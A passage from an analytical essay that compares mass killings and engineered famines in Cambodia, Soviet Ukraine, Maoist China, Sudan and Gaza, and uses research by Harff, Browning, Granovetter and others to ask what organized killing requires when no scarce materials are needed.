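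In The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*, the historian Henri Locard calls the wide interval "quite meaningless" and prefers a figure of about two million. That may well be close to the truth, but the interval is wide because nobody knows much about births, migration and wartime deaths in the 1970s. This imprecision hardly matters for the question of means, since even 1.2 million is 12 times the working line.

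Heuveline used the ages of the dead to separate violent deaths from the rest. Hunger and disease mostly kill small children and the old, while executions in Cambodia peaked among adults, especially men. He therefore assumed the highest level of non-violent mortality that the population data would allow and counted the remaining deaths as violent. His median estimate of violent deaths is 1.09 million, about 57 per cent of the excess deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.73 to 1.46 million.

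Surveys give a lower share of violent deaths. Relatives whom Marek Sliwinski interviewed between 1989 and 1991 attributed 37.5 per cent of deaths to execution and 35.4 per cent to famine, while another 12.5 per cent of the people they listed were still missing. Heuveline thinks a sensible allocation of the missing would bring Sliwinski's violent share to between 39 and 45 per cent. Investigators have also mapped mass graves that they believe hold about 1.1 million bodies, but they disagree over whether all of those people died violently. Violence probably killed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the victims, with hunger, overwork and untreated disease killing the rest, and either group of deaths would count as mass killing by itself.

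#### A small army and a large population

The Khmer Rouge army is usually said to have had about 68,000 soldiers when it took Phnom Penh. Using Heuveline's population figure of 8.1 million, that is one soldier for every 119 Cambodians. *Closing Order of Co-Investigating Judges You Bunleng and Marcel Lemonde* (2010) describes the army as a core institution of the state, because the party relied so heavily on force to carry out its policies.

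The soldiers had help from party officials who ran the cooperatives, unit chiefs who watched the workers, local militias and prison guards. No firm count of these people exists, so the ratio leaves them out and overstates how few enforcers there were. The army was still strikingly small, but its victims were unarmed, hungry and scattered across the countryside, many among strangers. The Khmer Rouge had also controlled most rural areas for two years or more before its victory, which gave it time to install its own people in the villages.

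### Ukraine, 1932–33

The Soviet government began forcing peasants into collective farms on a large scale in the winter of 1929–30. The farms had to deliver a fixed quantity of grain to the state at low prices, and the state used it to feed the cities and earn foreign currency. When the 1932 harvest fell short, the government kept demanding grain that many villages could not spare.

The Soviet government's measures grew harsher over about six months. A law of August 1932 made stealing collective-farm property punishable by death or, in milder cases, ten years in prison, and the courts applied it to people who had taken small amounts of grain from the fields. In the autumn, brigades of officials and activists searched houses and yards for hidden stores. From November, they could fine households that owed grain by taking their meat and potatoes, which families would have eaten in place of grain.

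Officials also blacklisted villages that had missed their quotas. A blacklisted village could no longer receive manufactured goods or trade freely, and it had to repay its loans early. This punished everyone there, including those who had delivered their share.

In January 1933 Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government, ordered the authorities to stop hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a neighbouring region of Russia where many Ukrainians lived. By mid-March the police had caught about 220,000 people and sent most of them back. A new internal passport system also kept peasants out of the larger cities, because they generally did not receive passports.

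The two main demographic estimates of excess deaths in Ukraine are 2.6 million, by Jacques Vallin and his colleagues in 2002, and 3.9 million, by a team that included Omelian Rudnytskyi and Oleh Wolowyna in 2015. Both groups had to use censuses taken several years apart and registers that missed many deaths, so their results depend on assumptions about migration and under-registration. Politicians have sometimes used figures of seven million or more, which these studies don't support. Well over a million people also starved in Kazakhstan, and many others in southern Russia.

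#### Why Ukrainians died at a higher rate

Ukraine could have suffered more simply because it was a major grain region and the state took grain mostly from such regions. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) tested this explanation in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, using new regional data from the interwar Soviet Union.

Markevich and colleagues found that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine there, so a bad harvest can't explain the deaths unless something also removed the food. When they compared regions, mortality in 1933 was unrelated to agricultural productivity but rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population before the famine. They found the same pattern outside Ukraine, which makes it hard to blame only the republic's own officials or weather that happened to strike Ukraine.

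Markevich and colleagues also found anti-Ukrainian bias in the grain figures. The larger a region's ethnic Ukrainian share, the more grain the state took and the less the region kept. This held for both the procurement plans and the amounts collected, which suggests that the bias did not come only from overzealous local officials. Restrictions on movement made mortality worse. In the working-paper version, they calculate that anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy explains up to 92 per cent of famine deaths in Ukraine and up to 77 per cent in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus together. About half of that effect came through grain procurement.

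Those "up to" figures are uncertain because they compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if a region's ethnic make-up had not affected policy. The ethnic Ukrainian share might also partly stand in for something else that mattered to the Soviet government, such as peasants' resistance to collectivization. Still, a poor harvest alone does not easily explain why a region's ethnic make-up predicted its mortality but its productivity did not.

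### China, 1959–61

China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong began in 1958 to industrialize the country rapidly. The government merged collective farms into huge communes with communal canteens, and diverted peasants to construction and backyard steel-making. Officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. Exports rose between 1957 and 1959 despite the shortages.

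Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) report in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that rural areas that produced more food per person had higher mortality, but only in the famine years. They also calculate that rural areas on average kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if everybody had received a similar amount. They therefore had to explain why food was distributed so unevenly, and why people in the better farming areas got less of it.

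Their explanation is the procurement system. The state set quotas according to what it expected a region to grow and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest in time. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that it leaves every village the same planned ration of 200 kilograms of grain per person and takes the rest, and that the harvest then comes in 15 per cent below expectations everywhere:

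| Kilograms of grain per person | Less productive village | More productive village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 220 | 300 |
| Quota | 20 | 100 |
| Actual harvest | 187 | 255 |
| Left after the quota | 167 | 155 |

The more productive village grew much more grain than the other but ended up with less. If a person needs 160 kilograms to survive, people in that village starve even though the two villages together kept an average of 161 kilograms per person.

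In general, if a village expects a harvest E, the planned ration is R, and the harvest falls short by a fraction s, the state takes E − R and the village keeps:

(1 − s)E − (E − R) = R − sE

The loss, sE, is larger where the expected harvest is larger. The village bears the whole of it because the quota does not move.

The usual account of the famine puts more weight on false reports, which fit the same arithmetic. If the harvest is a normal A but officials overstate it by a fraction x, the quota becomes (1 + x)A − R, and the village keeps R − xA. An exaggerated report therefore has the same effect as an unexpected crop failure, and it again does more harm where more grain grows. In the model, a rigid quota and a bad year are enough to cause famine even if nobody lies.

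Meng and colleagues give evidence that the pattern across regions would not have occurred without this inflexible system, but they don't claim it caused every death. A rigid quota can't explain why the harvest fell, or why the leadership was so slow to send grain back once people were starving.

The Chinese and Soviet governments both killed by taking too much grain from the countryside, but the patterns of mortality suggest different reasons for who lost the most. In China, mortality was higher where farmland was more productive, as one would expect from a rule that hits the best farmland hardest, whereas in the Soviet Union, including Ukraine, it varied with ethnicity.

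Estimates of the Chinese death toll run from 16.5 to 45 million, and 30 to 33 million births were lost or postponed. The high figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter. The journalist Yang Jisheng, whose father starved in the famine, estimated 36 million. Much of the disagreement is over how many deaths went unregistered and what mortality would have been in normal years. Even the lowest estimate exceeds all the other deaths discussed in this section combined.

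### Did the leaders mean to kill?

Whether these governments meant to kill is a separate question from how people died, and for the famines it is the more disputed one. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group", so a government that deliberately kills millions of its own people as class enemies can fall outside the definition.

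Cambodia is the easiest case in which to show intent, because the Khmer Rouge executed hundreds of thousands of people. In 2018 the ECCC convicted two of the surviving leaders, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and Nuon Chea also of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim minority. It classed the treatment of the Khmer majority as crimes against humanity. It is harder to judge whether the leaders intended the starvation. The historian Ben Kiernan stresses tight central control and racial ideology, whereas Michael Vickery stressed peasant anger and the large differences between regions. The leaders probably wanted a big rice surplus more than they wanted peasants dead, since they needed peasants to grow the rice. But they kept exporting food and feeding the army first while civilians starved. The ECCC found that both living conditions and deliberate killings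 caused deaths at the dam sites.

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* and Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* are the best-known books that treat the Ukrainian famine as an assault on Ukraine. Applebaum points to the blacklists, the closing of the borders and the simultaneous attack on Ukrainian cultural and political life. In *The Years of Hunger*, R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that Stalin's policies were brutal and misguided but that he did not set out to starve people. They note that Moscow reduced Ukraine's grain quota more than once and issued some food aid in 1933. Conquest later told them that he did not think Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose, but that Stalin could have prevented it and instead put other interests first.

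The regional data narrow this dispute but do not settle it. NBER's *The Disproportionate Death of Ukrainians in the Soviet Great Famine* (2021), a summary of the economists' work, attributes the higher Ukrainian mortality largely to "intentionally biased economic policies". If that is right, it counts against the view that Ukrainians died at higher rates only because they lived in grain regions. But a leader can intend to take more from a group he distrusts without intending its members to die. The order of January 1933 is perhaps stronger evidence that the deaths were intended, because the hunger was obvious by then and the order blocked one of the few ways to escape it.

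The case for reckless policy, rather than intent to kill, is stronger for China. The model of Meng and colleagues explains the famine without assuming that anyone wished to kill, and the people who suffered most lived in regions that the state relied on for grain. Yang blames a political system in which officials could not safely report bad news. Dikötter puts more weight on coercion, and estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings, torture or summary execution. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. The worst of the famine came afterwards, and those later deaths are much harder to call an unforeseeable accident, whatever Mao had intended in 1958.

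These distinctions are central to guilt, but they matter much less to the chokepoint argument, which is about what a killer needs. Grain collectors, guarded stores and closed roads starve people the same way whether the person giving the orders wants deaths, accepts them or refuses to believe they are happening. The term "engineered famine", meaning mass starvation that those in control of food caused or knowingly prolonged, can therefore cover all three cases without implying that the leaders were equally guilty.

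If the Chinese famine was mainly a blunder, it still shows that these means can kill tens of millions, but it is weaker evidence that someone could do so deliberately. But it may be easier to recruit people for a killing that nobody calls a killing. An official who confiscates grain can believe that he is punishing hoarders or feeding the workers, whereas the organizers of the Rwandan genocide had to find people who would attack their neighbours.

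### Starvation in the wars in Sudan and Gaza

Recent cases come from sieges and blockades. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed body that monitors hunger, grades food shortages in five phases. *Global hunger monitor declares famine in Sudan's El Fasher city* (Al Mahmoud, 2025) lists the IPC's criteria for famine: at least one household in five is desperately short of food, acute malnutrition affects 30 per cent of children, and hunger kills more than two people in every 10,000 each day.

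Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. The RSF besieged the city of El Fasher in Darfur for 18 months and cut off its food before capturing it in October 2025. In November the IPC reported famine there and in Kadugli, a town further east that the RSF had also besieged. Aid lorries had just reached Kadugli for the first time in over a year. In February 2026 the army said it had broken the siege of Kadugli, according to Reuters' *Malnutrition reaches famine levels in two more areas of Sudan’s North Darfur* (2026).

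Child malnutrition passed the famine threshold in two districts that had taken in tens of thousands of people who fled El Fasher. In one of them, Um Baru, it reached 52.9 per cent. The IPC did not formally declare famine in either district. TRT World's *UN: Famine hits Al Fasher and Kadugli* gives the IPC's nationwide figure of 375,000 people in the highest phase in September 2025. Pan-African News Wire's *19.5 Million Sudanese Face Acute Food Insecurity as Famine Risk Grows* (2026) gives 135,000 from the IPC's next analysis, with a rise to about 200,000 expected in the lean season.

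By October 2026 conditions in Sudan were worsening again. UN News' *Sudan: Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* describes a severe El Niño drought alongside the fighting, attacks on two lorries working for the World Food Programme, and a humanitarian appeal that was less than half funded. The hunger therefore has several causes, and not all of it can be attributed to a starvation policy. But the IPC's Famine Review Committee does not treat it as a natural disaster. According to Lebanon24's *Sudan Facing the Worst Scenarios* (in Arabic), the committee considers that the systems people need to survive have come under systematic attack.

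Both sides in Sudan deny obstructing aid and blame each other. The army-led government suspended cooperation with the IPC in December 2024, accusing the monitor of unreliable reporting that undermined the country's sovereignty. After El Fasher fell, the RSF's leader admitted that his men had committed abuses there and promised an investigation.

Israel is accused of starving people in Gaza. It controls most of what enters the territory and stopped all supplies for about eleven weeks from March 2025. In August 2025 the IPC found famine in the governorate that includes Gaza City and put more than half a million people in its highest phase of food insecurity. The UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, blamed "systematic obstruction" by Israel. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav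 Gallant, on charges that include starvation as a method of warfare.

Israel rejects all of this. Netanyahu called the famine finding a lie and said Israel's policy was to prevent starvation. Israeli officials said the IPC had used partial data and sources linked to Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, and had ignored aid that did get in. They also accused Hamas of stealing supplies and the UN of failing to distribute them. More food entered after a ceasefire in October 2025, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. That improvement suggests lack of access had been a large part of the problem, though it does not show who was responsible or what they intended.

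Local famines of this kind kill far fewer people than the great famines of the twentieth century. At the IPC's threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, hunger kills 7.3 per cent of a population in a year. A besieger would have to hold about 1.4 million people at that death rate for a year to cause 100,000 deaths. A siege of one city will usually kill fewer people than that unless the death rate rises far above the threshold.

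### How many enforcers hunger needs

Hunger seems to need fewer killers per death than killing by hand. Heuveline's figure of 1.9 million deaths works out to 28 for each of the Khmer Rouge's 68,000 soldiers, compared with three or four per perpetrator in Rwanda. The roughly 800,000 non-violent deaths alone come to 12 per soldier.

These ratios are not fully comparable, because the Rwandan figure counts everyone who joined an attack, while the Cambodian one leaves out officials, guards and militiamen who were not in the army. But the overall Cambodian ratio would fall to the Rwandan level only if there had been more than 500,000 enforcers, about one Cambodian in 15, so a better count would probably still show a gap. Comparable figures for Ukraine and China would be hard to produce, because it is unclear who should count as an enforcer. A man who searched a cottage for grain clearly was one,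 but a railway clerk who refused to sell a ticket may have been one too.

The Cambodian regime's higher death toll per enforcer also depended on how long it ruled. The Khmer Rouge held power for 1,361 days, while the Rwandan genocide lasted about 100. The regime caused about 0.02 deaths per soldier per day, compared with about 0.03 per perpetrator per day in Rwanda. By that measure, hunger and forced labour, even combined with mass executions, killed no faster than machetes.

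To keep killing people through hunger and forced labour, a government has to hold the territory the whole time. It must control the food stores, or people will eat what is in them, and the roads, because starving people try to leave and others try to bring food in. The Soviet police turned back peasants at railway stations, and the Khmer Rouge made it extremely difficult to leave the country. Controlling food helps a government keep this hold because it can feed its own enforcers first. In Cambodia, soldiers had priority for the rice that the prisoners of the cooperatives grew.

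These killings required no material that an outside inspector could have withheld. Foreign governments could have refused to buy Soviet or Chinese grain, but the state would still have held it. Outsiders can sometimes supply food, as the lorries that reached Kadugli did, but only if whoever controls the road lets them through or loses control of it.

Hunger is an even stronger counterexample than Rwanda to the universal version of the chokepoint argument, at least in scale. It is weaker evidence against the small-group version, because a few hundred people might carry out a massacre with machetes but could not hold a province's granaries and roads for a year. Of the accused in these cases, only the RSF was not a government when the starvation began, and it had enough troops to besiege a city for 18 months.

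## What organized killing needs in place of scarce materials

The killings in Rwanda, Cambodia, Ukraine and China used different methods, but they relied on much the same things:

- leaders who decide to kill, or to continue a policy that they can see is killing people
- an organizing core, meaning the officials, soldiers and militia members who start the killing, recruit others and direct them
- impunity, in the sense that nobody who could stop the killers does so while they are at work
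- a way to identify the victims and keep them from leaving
- recruits, or at least bystanders who comply
- usually, a war or political upheaval

Studying only cases that ended in mass death can't show which of these matter, because many countries may have had the same things without a massacre. Comparative research is more informative when it includes countries where no killing followed.

### War and upheaval

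The best-known statistical comparison came from a US government effort to predict genocide. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities went on to commit genocide or "politicide", her word for the mass murder of people for their politics.

Her full list for the period has 37 such episodes, and all but one began during or just after a political upheaval. The exception is Syria in 1981–82, where the government faced a rebellion too small to meet her definition of a revolutionary war. But upheaval is much more common than genocide. In 91 of her 126 cases of upheaval, no genocide or politicide followed. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) cites research in which states targeted civilians in only a fifth to a third of all wars.

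Harff then looked for conditions, measured a year beforehand, that separated the 35 cases from the 91. Each odds ratio below divides the odds of genocide or politicide in countries with a condition by the odds in countries without it.

| Condition in a country already in upheaval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Little trade with other countries | 2.58 |
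| Rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Rulers whose ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating a category of people | 2.55 |
| More severe upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

In her model, a country in upheaval with none of these conditions has a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide or politicide. Autocracy alone raises this to about 9 per cent, and all six conditions together raise it to 90 per cent (95 per cent interval: 66 to 98). Ethnic diversity by itself makes no difference.

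Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 cases where mass killing followed and 66 of the 91 where it did not. Mass killing followed in about half of the 51 cases it flagged as dangerous, compared with 9 of the 75 it did not flag. That is a real difference, but Harff tested the model on the same cases she used to fit it. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-examined it with more than ten years of new data and concluded that it does not give a usable forecast without adjustments. It is more convincing as a description of where these killings have happened.

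### Leaders who choose killing

Even in the most dangerous conditions, somebody has to decide to kill. In *Final Solutions*, Valentino argues that the impetus for mass killing usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, who see it as a way to achieve their main goals or counter threats to their power. He thinks they often manage it without the active support of the wider society. He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, whoever the victims are, so his argument covers roughly the scale at issue here.

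Stanton, in a review also titled *Final Solutions*, objects that Valentino plays down how often leaders' goals come from nationalism, ethnic hatred and racism. Some mass killing was also bad strategy. In Leader Maynard's example, the Guatemalan army answered a guerrilla war by massacring Maya communities, which drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. He argues that leaders who order such killings do think about security, but that an extreme ideology convinces them that unarmed people are a threat and guilty of serious crimes, and that there is no alternative to killing them.

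Straus's *Making and Unmaking Nations* tests the role of ideas by comparing Rwanda and Sudan, where genocide took place, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where it could have but did not. He gives three explanations for the difference in *Killing Campaigns*, an account of the research written for HFG, which funded its early stages. Leaders are readier to use mass violence when a war makes them feel more threatened. Their choices also depend on the country's "founding narrative", the story its leaders tell about whom the nation belongs to. And some economies give leaders a reason to hold back.

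Côte d'Ivoire illustrates the last two. Its economy depended on cocoa exports, which a campaign of massacres would have wrecked. Its first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had presented the country as a nation of many peoples that settled its quarrels by dialogue, while Rwanda's first governments had described theirs as a nation that the Hutu majority had won back from the Tutsi. Five countries are too few to measure how much such narratives matter, and a narrative is easier to identify once the outcome is known. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that war and ethnic division are enough to cause mass killing.

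The wish to destroy a group is probably not very rare. Plenty of people hold the beliefs that Leader Maynard describes without commanding anyone.

### An armed core that nobody stops

The organizing core can be small. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of fewer than 500 men sent to occupied Poland. Between July 1942 and November 1943, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews with ordinary firearms, about 76 for each man, and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. The total of 83,000 victims is close to the working threshold of 100,000 deaths.

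But the German state had already done most of the preparation. It had registered and impoverished the victims and confined many of them to ghettos. It also supplied the trains, the death camp and auxiliary guards, and its army held the country. Without a state's support, five hundred men with the same rifles could hardly have gone from town to town for sixteen months.

The state does not have to be strong. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, points out that militias have done much of the killing in recent genocides, often because the government was too weak to do it alone. He arranges mass killing along a spectrum that runs from nuclear war, in which a tiny part of the state could kill on an enormous scale, through death camps and then counter-insurgency by soldiers and local militias, to the anarchy of a collapsed state. A government that relies on militias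 needs many people but hardly any materials, whereas nuclear war requires very rare ones.

Killing with simple means is also slow, so the killers need impunity. The first massacre by Battalion 101, at the village of Józefów, took most of a day and killed about 1,500 people. A lone gunman can usually continue only until the police arrive. If the government is doing the killing, or has told the police to ignore it, the main danger to the killers comes from a rebel army or a foreign power. Harff thinks leaders of isolated countries are more likely to expect to get away with mass killing, which would explain why trade matters in her model. She also thinks the extremists in Rwanda had concluded that other countries would do little to punish them.

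### Finding and holding the victims

Perpetrators choose a mark that victims cannot easily get rid of. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) notes that assimilation and religious conversion often fail to protect people. Harff gives the example of Germans who had converted from Judaism to Christianity but whom the Nazis still treated as Jews. The mark may be recorded on identity cards, as in Rwanda, or remembered by neighbours, and neither source is hard to find.

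Stopping the victims from leaving is much harder. In August 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had just conquered much of northern Iraq, attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority, around Mount Sinjar. Its fighters knew whom they were looking for. Valeria Cetorelli and colleagues (2017) estimated from a household survey that about 3,100 Yazidis died and the group kidnapped another 6,800, together about 2.5 per cent of the Yazidi population in the area. Nearly everybody else fled, many of them up the mountain and then out through a corridor that Kurdish fighters opened with American air support. In Rwanda, where roadblocks and a curfew covered the country, most of the Tutsi died. The perpetrators' aims also differed, since the Islamic State wanted to enslave many of the Yazidi women and children, but many more Yazidis would surely have died or been captured without a way out.

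### Why people take part

Leader Maynard examines three popular explanations for why people kill in these campaigns: they are mad, humans are violent by nature, or someone forces them to. Five decades of research support none of these as a general account. Secret police forces and armies sometimes try to keep psychopaths and sadists out of their ranks. Most wars do not involve mass killing, which would be odd if violence broke out whenever order collapsed. Only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed because they would otherwise have died.

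The best-known example is Browning's policemen, many of whom were middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. On the morning of the Józefów massacre, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them what they had to do and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. After one man stepped forward and Trapp protected him from an angry captain, ten or twelve others followed. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it, some only after they had begun. The rest kept shooting, although refusing would not have put their lives in danger.

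He concludes that group pressure mattered a great deal, because a man who stepped out left an awful job to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. Daniel Goldhagen, using many of the same interrogation records, argued instead that the men killed because they shared a murderous antisemitism that was widespread in Germany. Antisemitism must have made it easier to shoot Jews than other people, but it does not explain why units elsewhere with no such history of hatred have behaved similarly. The case for group pressure also has a weakness, since the policemen gave their accounts to prosecutors in the 1960s, when admitting to hatred would have been unwise.

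Browning also drew on the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give a man in the next room a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. In a version where two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 reached 450 volts. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

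Milgram's finding that most people obey orders to harm a stranger is less certain than its fame suggests. In his follow-up survey, only a little over half of the volunteers said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful, and Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his archive that the believers were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers were not blindly obedient. They tended to refuse when the experimenter gave his bluntest order, that they had no other choice, and were more likely to continue when he appealed to the needs of the experiment. An hour in a laboratory is also a poor model for a unit that kills for more than a year. Still, the effect of two people refusing fits what happened at Józefów fairly well.

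Luft (2019), in *The Contribution of Social Movement Theory to Understanding Genocide*, lists the four mechanisms that researchers study most: obedience to authority, hostility between groups, pressure within a group, and dehumanization of the victims. Several often affect the same person, and people can go from killing to rescuing and back. Greed is another motive, and most of the people Rwanda's courts convicted were guilty only of property crimes.

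Threats seem to have mattered more in Rwanda than among the German police. The prisoners Straus interviewed often spoke of pressure from other Hutu and fear of the rebel army. They had an obvious reason to say so, and Luft warns that years in prison and government re-education may also have shaped such accounts. But if even part of what they said is true, the organizers could enlarge an attacking group with people who didn't particularly want to kill.

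### How one person can stop a crowd

We cannot predict how many people will join from those motives alone. Granovetter (1978) showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others he must see taking part before he joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 joins only after 80 others have.

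He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, the two of them are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

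The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Even if thresholds follow a bell curve, a small change in their spread can greatly change the crowd's final size. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the rule gives about 4 rioters if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13.

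Real crowds are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd. People who sometimes join earlier than expected fill gaps that would otherwise stop the process.

An organizing core can fill the gaps too. If an outsider who will riot whatever the others do joins Granovetter's second crowd, he and the window-breaker make two rioters, enough to bring in both people with a threshold of 2. Those four bring in the next two, and so on until everyone is rioting. A larger core can fill a wider gap. Rogall found that militiamen drew in several times their own number of Rwandan civilians, as one would expect if the militias filled such gaps. But he did not measure anyone's threshold, and the villagers may simply have been afraid of armed men.

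The same process worked against the killers at Józefów. Refusing also has a threshold, and ten or twelve men stepped forward only after they had seen one man do it safely.

### Public signals and private conviction

Granovetter's rioters can see one another, but people at home have to guess what others will do, so how they hear about a plan matters a great deal.

Suppose each of 100 villagers would join an attack if they expected at least 50 others to join, but not otherwise. A propagandist secretly visits each villager and persuades them that the attack is right. None of them knows about the other visits, so each expects few others to join, and all 100 stay home.

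If an official instead announces the plan at a meeting that everyone attends, each villager hears it and sees the others hearing it. The plan is now common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each villager can reasonably expect the others to turn up. Even those who dislike the plan may come if they expect the rest to come and do not want their absence to be noticed. Under the rule above, this village has two stable outcomes, one where nobody turns up and one where everybody does. The secret visits leave the village at the first, but the meeting can move it to the second without changing anyone's beliefs about right and wrong.

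Events in Butare, in southern Rwanda, are consistent with this. Its prefect, the only Tutsi to hold that office in the country, kept most of the province fairly calm for almost two weeks after the president's plane came down. The government then dismissed him. On 19 April 1994 the interim president went to Butare to install a successor, and in a speech he told people who were not ready to "work" to get out of the way. Large-scale killing began within days. Few people there can have changed their minds about their Tutsi neighbours so quickly, but they had learned in public what the government wanted and that nobody in authority would protect those who held back. Soldiers also arrived in the town around the same time, so the killing can't be attributed to the speech alone.

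Private conviction still matters. The people who start the killing need a reason to act before anyone else does, and propaganda that lowers everyone's threshold for joining in makes a crowd easier to mobilize. A public signal works only if it is credible, so an official who can punish refusal has a large advantage over a stranger making the same announcement.

### Has anyone done it without a state?

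In 15 of Harff's 37 episodes, even the low estimate of deaths is at least 100,000, though she warns that some of her figures are little more than guesses. A government or one of the contending authorities in a civil war took part in every one of them, but her definition guarantees this by requiring the authorities to be complicit. She left out the killing of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966 because private groups carried it out without the government's complicity. Estimates of that death toll rarely exceed 30,000, so including it would not have added a case of 100,000 deaths without the authorities' complicity.

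Terrorism provides an independent check because mostly groups without a state carry it out. Anderton and Brauer estimate that all recorded terrorist attacks killed about 380,000 people worldwide over nearly 50 years. That is fewer than the Rwandan genocide killed.

Indonesia in 1965–66 looks like one of the harder cases, in which crowds or local bands seem to have done most of the killing. After conspirators kidnapped and killed several senior generals, the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, and between 500,000 and one million people died in the massacres that followed. Ahram describes Islamic youth groups armed with scythes and swords, and killings in the countryside that resembled mob attacks more than military operations. Many of the killers were settling local quarrels over land or religion.

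But the army had started the campaign, and its officers oversaw it. The killing also subsided once General Suharto had replaced President Sukarno and the Communist Party was no longer a threat. Some Islamic leaders wanted to go on to purge the country of other influences, but the army held them back. Jess Melvin's *The Army and the Indonesian Genocide* (2018) uses military records from the province of Aceh to argue that the army directed the violence much more closely than earlier writers had thought. The Indonesian case shows that an army can leave much of the killing to civilians with blades, but it gives little reason to think that the civilians could have done it without the army.

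The massacres in rural China during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966, are more puzzling because the central government does not seem to have ordered them. In 1967 and 1968 villagers in Guangxi, Guangdong and other provinces, often using farm tools, killed neighbours whom the state had classified as landlords, rich peasants or other enemies. The sociologists Andrew Walder and Yang Su (2003) used county histories to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in the rural violence of those years, including those who died in factional fighting and official purges.

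Su's *Collective Killings in Rural China during the Cultural Revolution* (2011) finds that local officials and village militias organized most of the massacres. Beijing had told them to look for class enemies, and was then too weak or too distracted to restrain them. Luft quotes Su's term for such events, "a state-sponsored social movement", in which ordinary citizens take part but the leaders and resources come from within the state. The state had also given every family an official class label, which served as a list of victims. The massacres therefore required local power, but not an order from a national leader.

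The Islamic State came closest to building the requirements from nothing. It began as an insurgent group, but by late 2014 it governed several million people in Iraq and Syria, with courts, taxes, prisons and, by American estimates, 20,000 to 31,500 fighters. By then its neighbours and the United States were bombing it. Many of its commanders had been officers under Saddam Hussein, and it had captured large stocks of weapons from the Iraqi army. Even so, it is known to have killed tens of thousands of civilians and prisoners at most. Even if it started as a small group in the relevant sense, it had stopped being one well before its worst massacres.

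When Britain partitioned India in August 1947, Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs attacked one another across Punjab, and at least 12 million people fled. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to two million. Neither new government ordered the killing, and both tried to stop it. The old provincial administration had collapsed, many of the police had taken sides, and the joint military force meant to keep order in Punjab lasted only about a month.

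Partition is the one case here in which well over 100,000 people died without a national government or its army behind the killing. The killers had impunity because the state had collapsed, whereas in Rwanda the state was on their side. Sikh bands and party militias organized attacks on villages and refugee trains, and troops from some of the princely states, which had their own rulers and armies, joined in. Many of the attackers had fought for Britain in the Second World War. Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson (2012) found that ethnically mixed districts whose veterans had seen more combat generally lost more of their minority population, which they attribute to the organizational skills that men learn in war.

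The deaths in Punjab also came from many local campaigns by groups on opposing sides. No single band or militia is known to have killed close to 100,000 people, and none caused the collapse that left it free to kill.

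## How far radio and social media recruited killers

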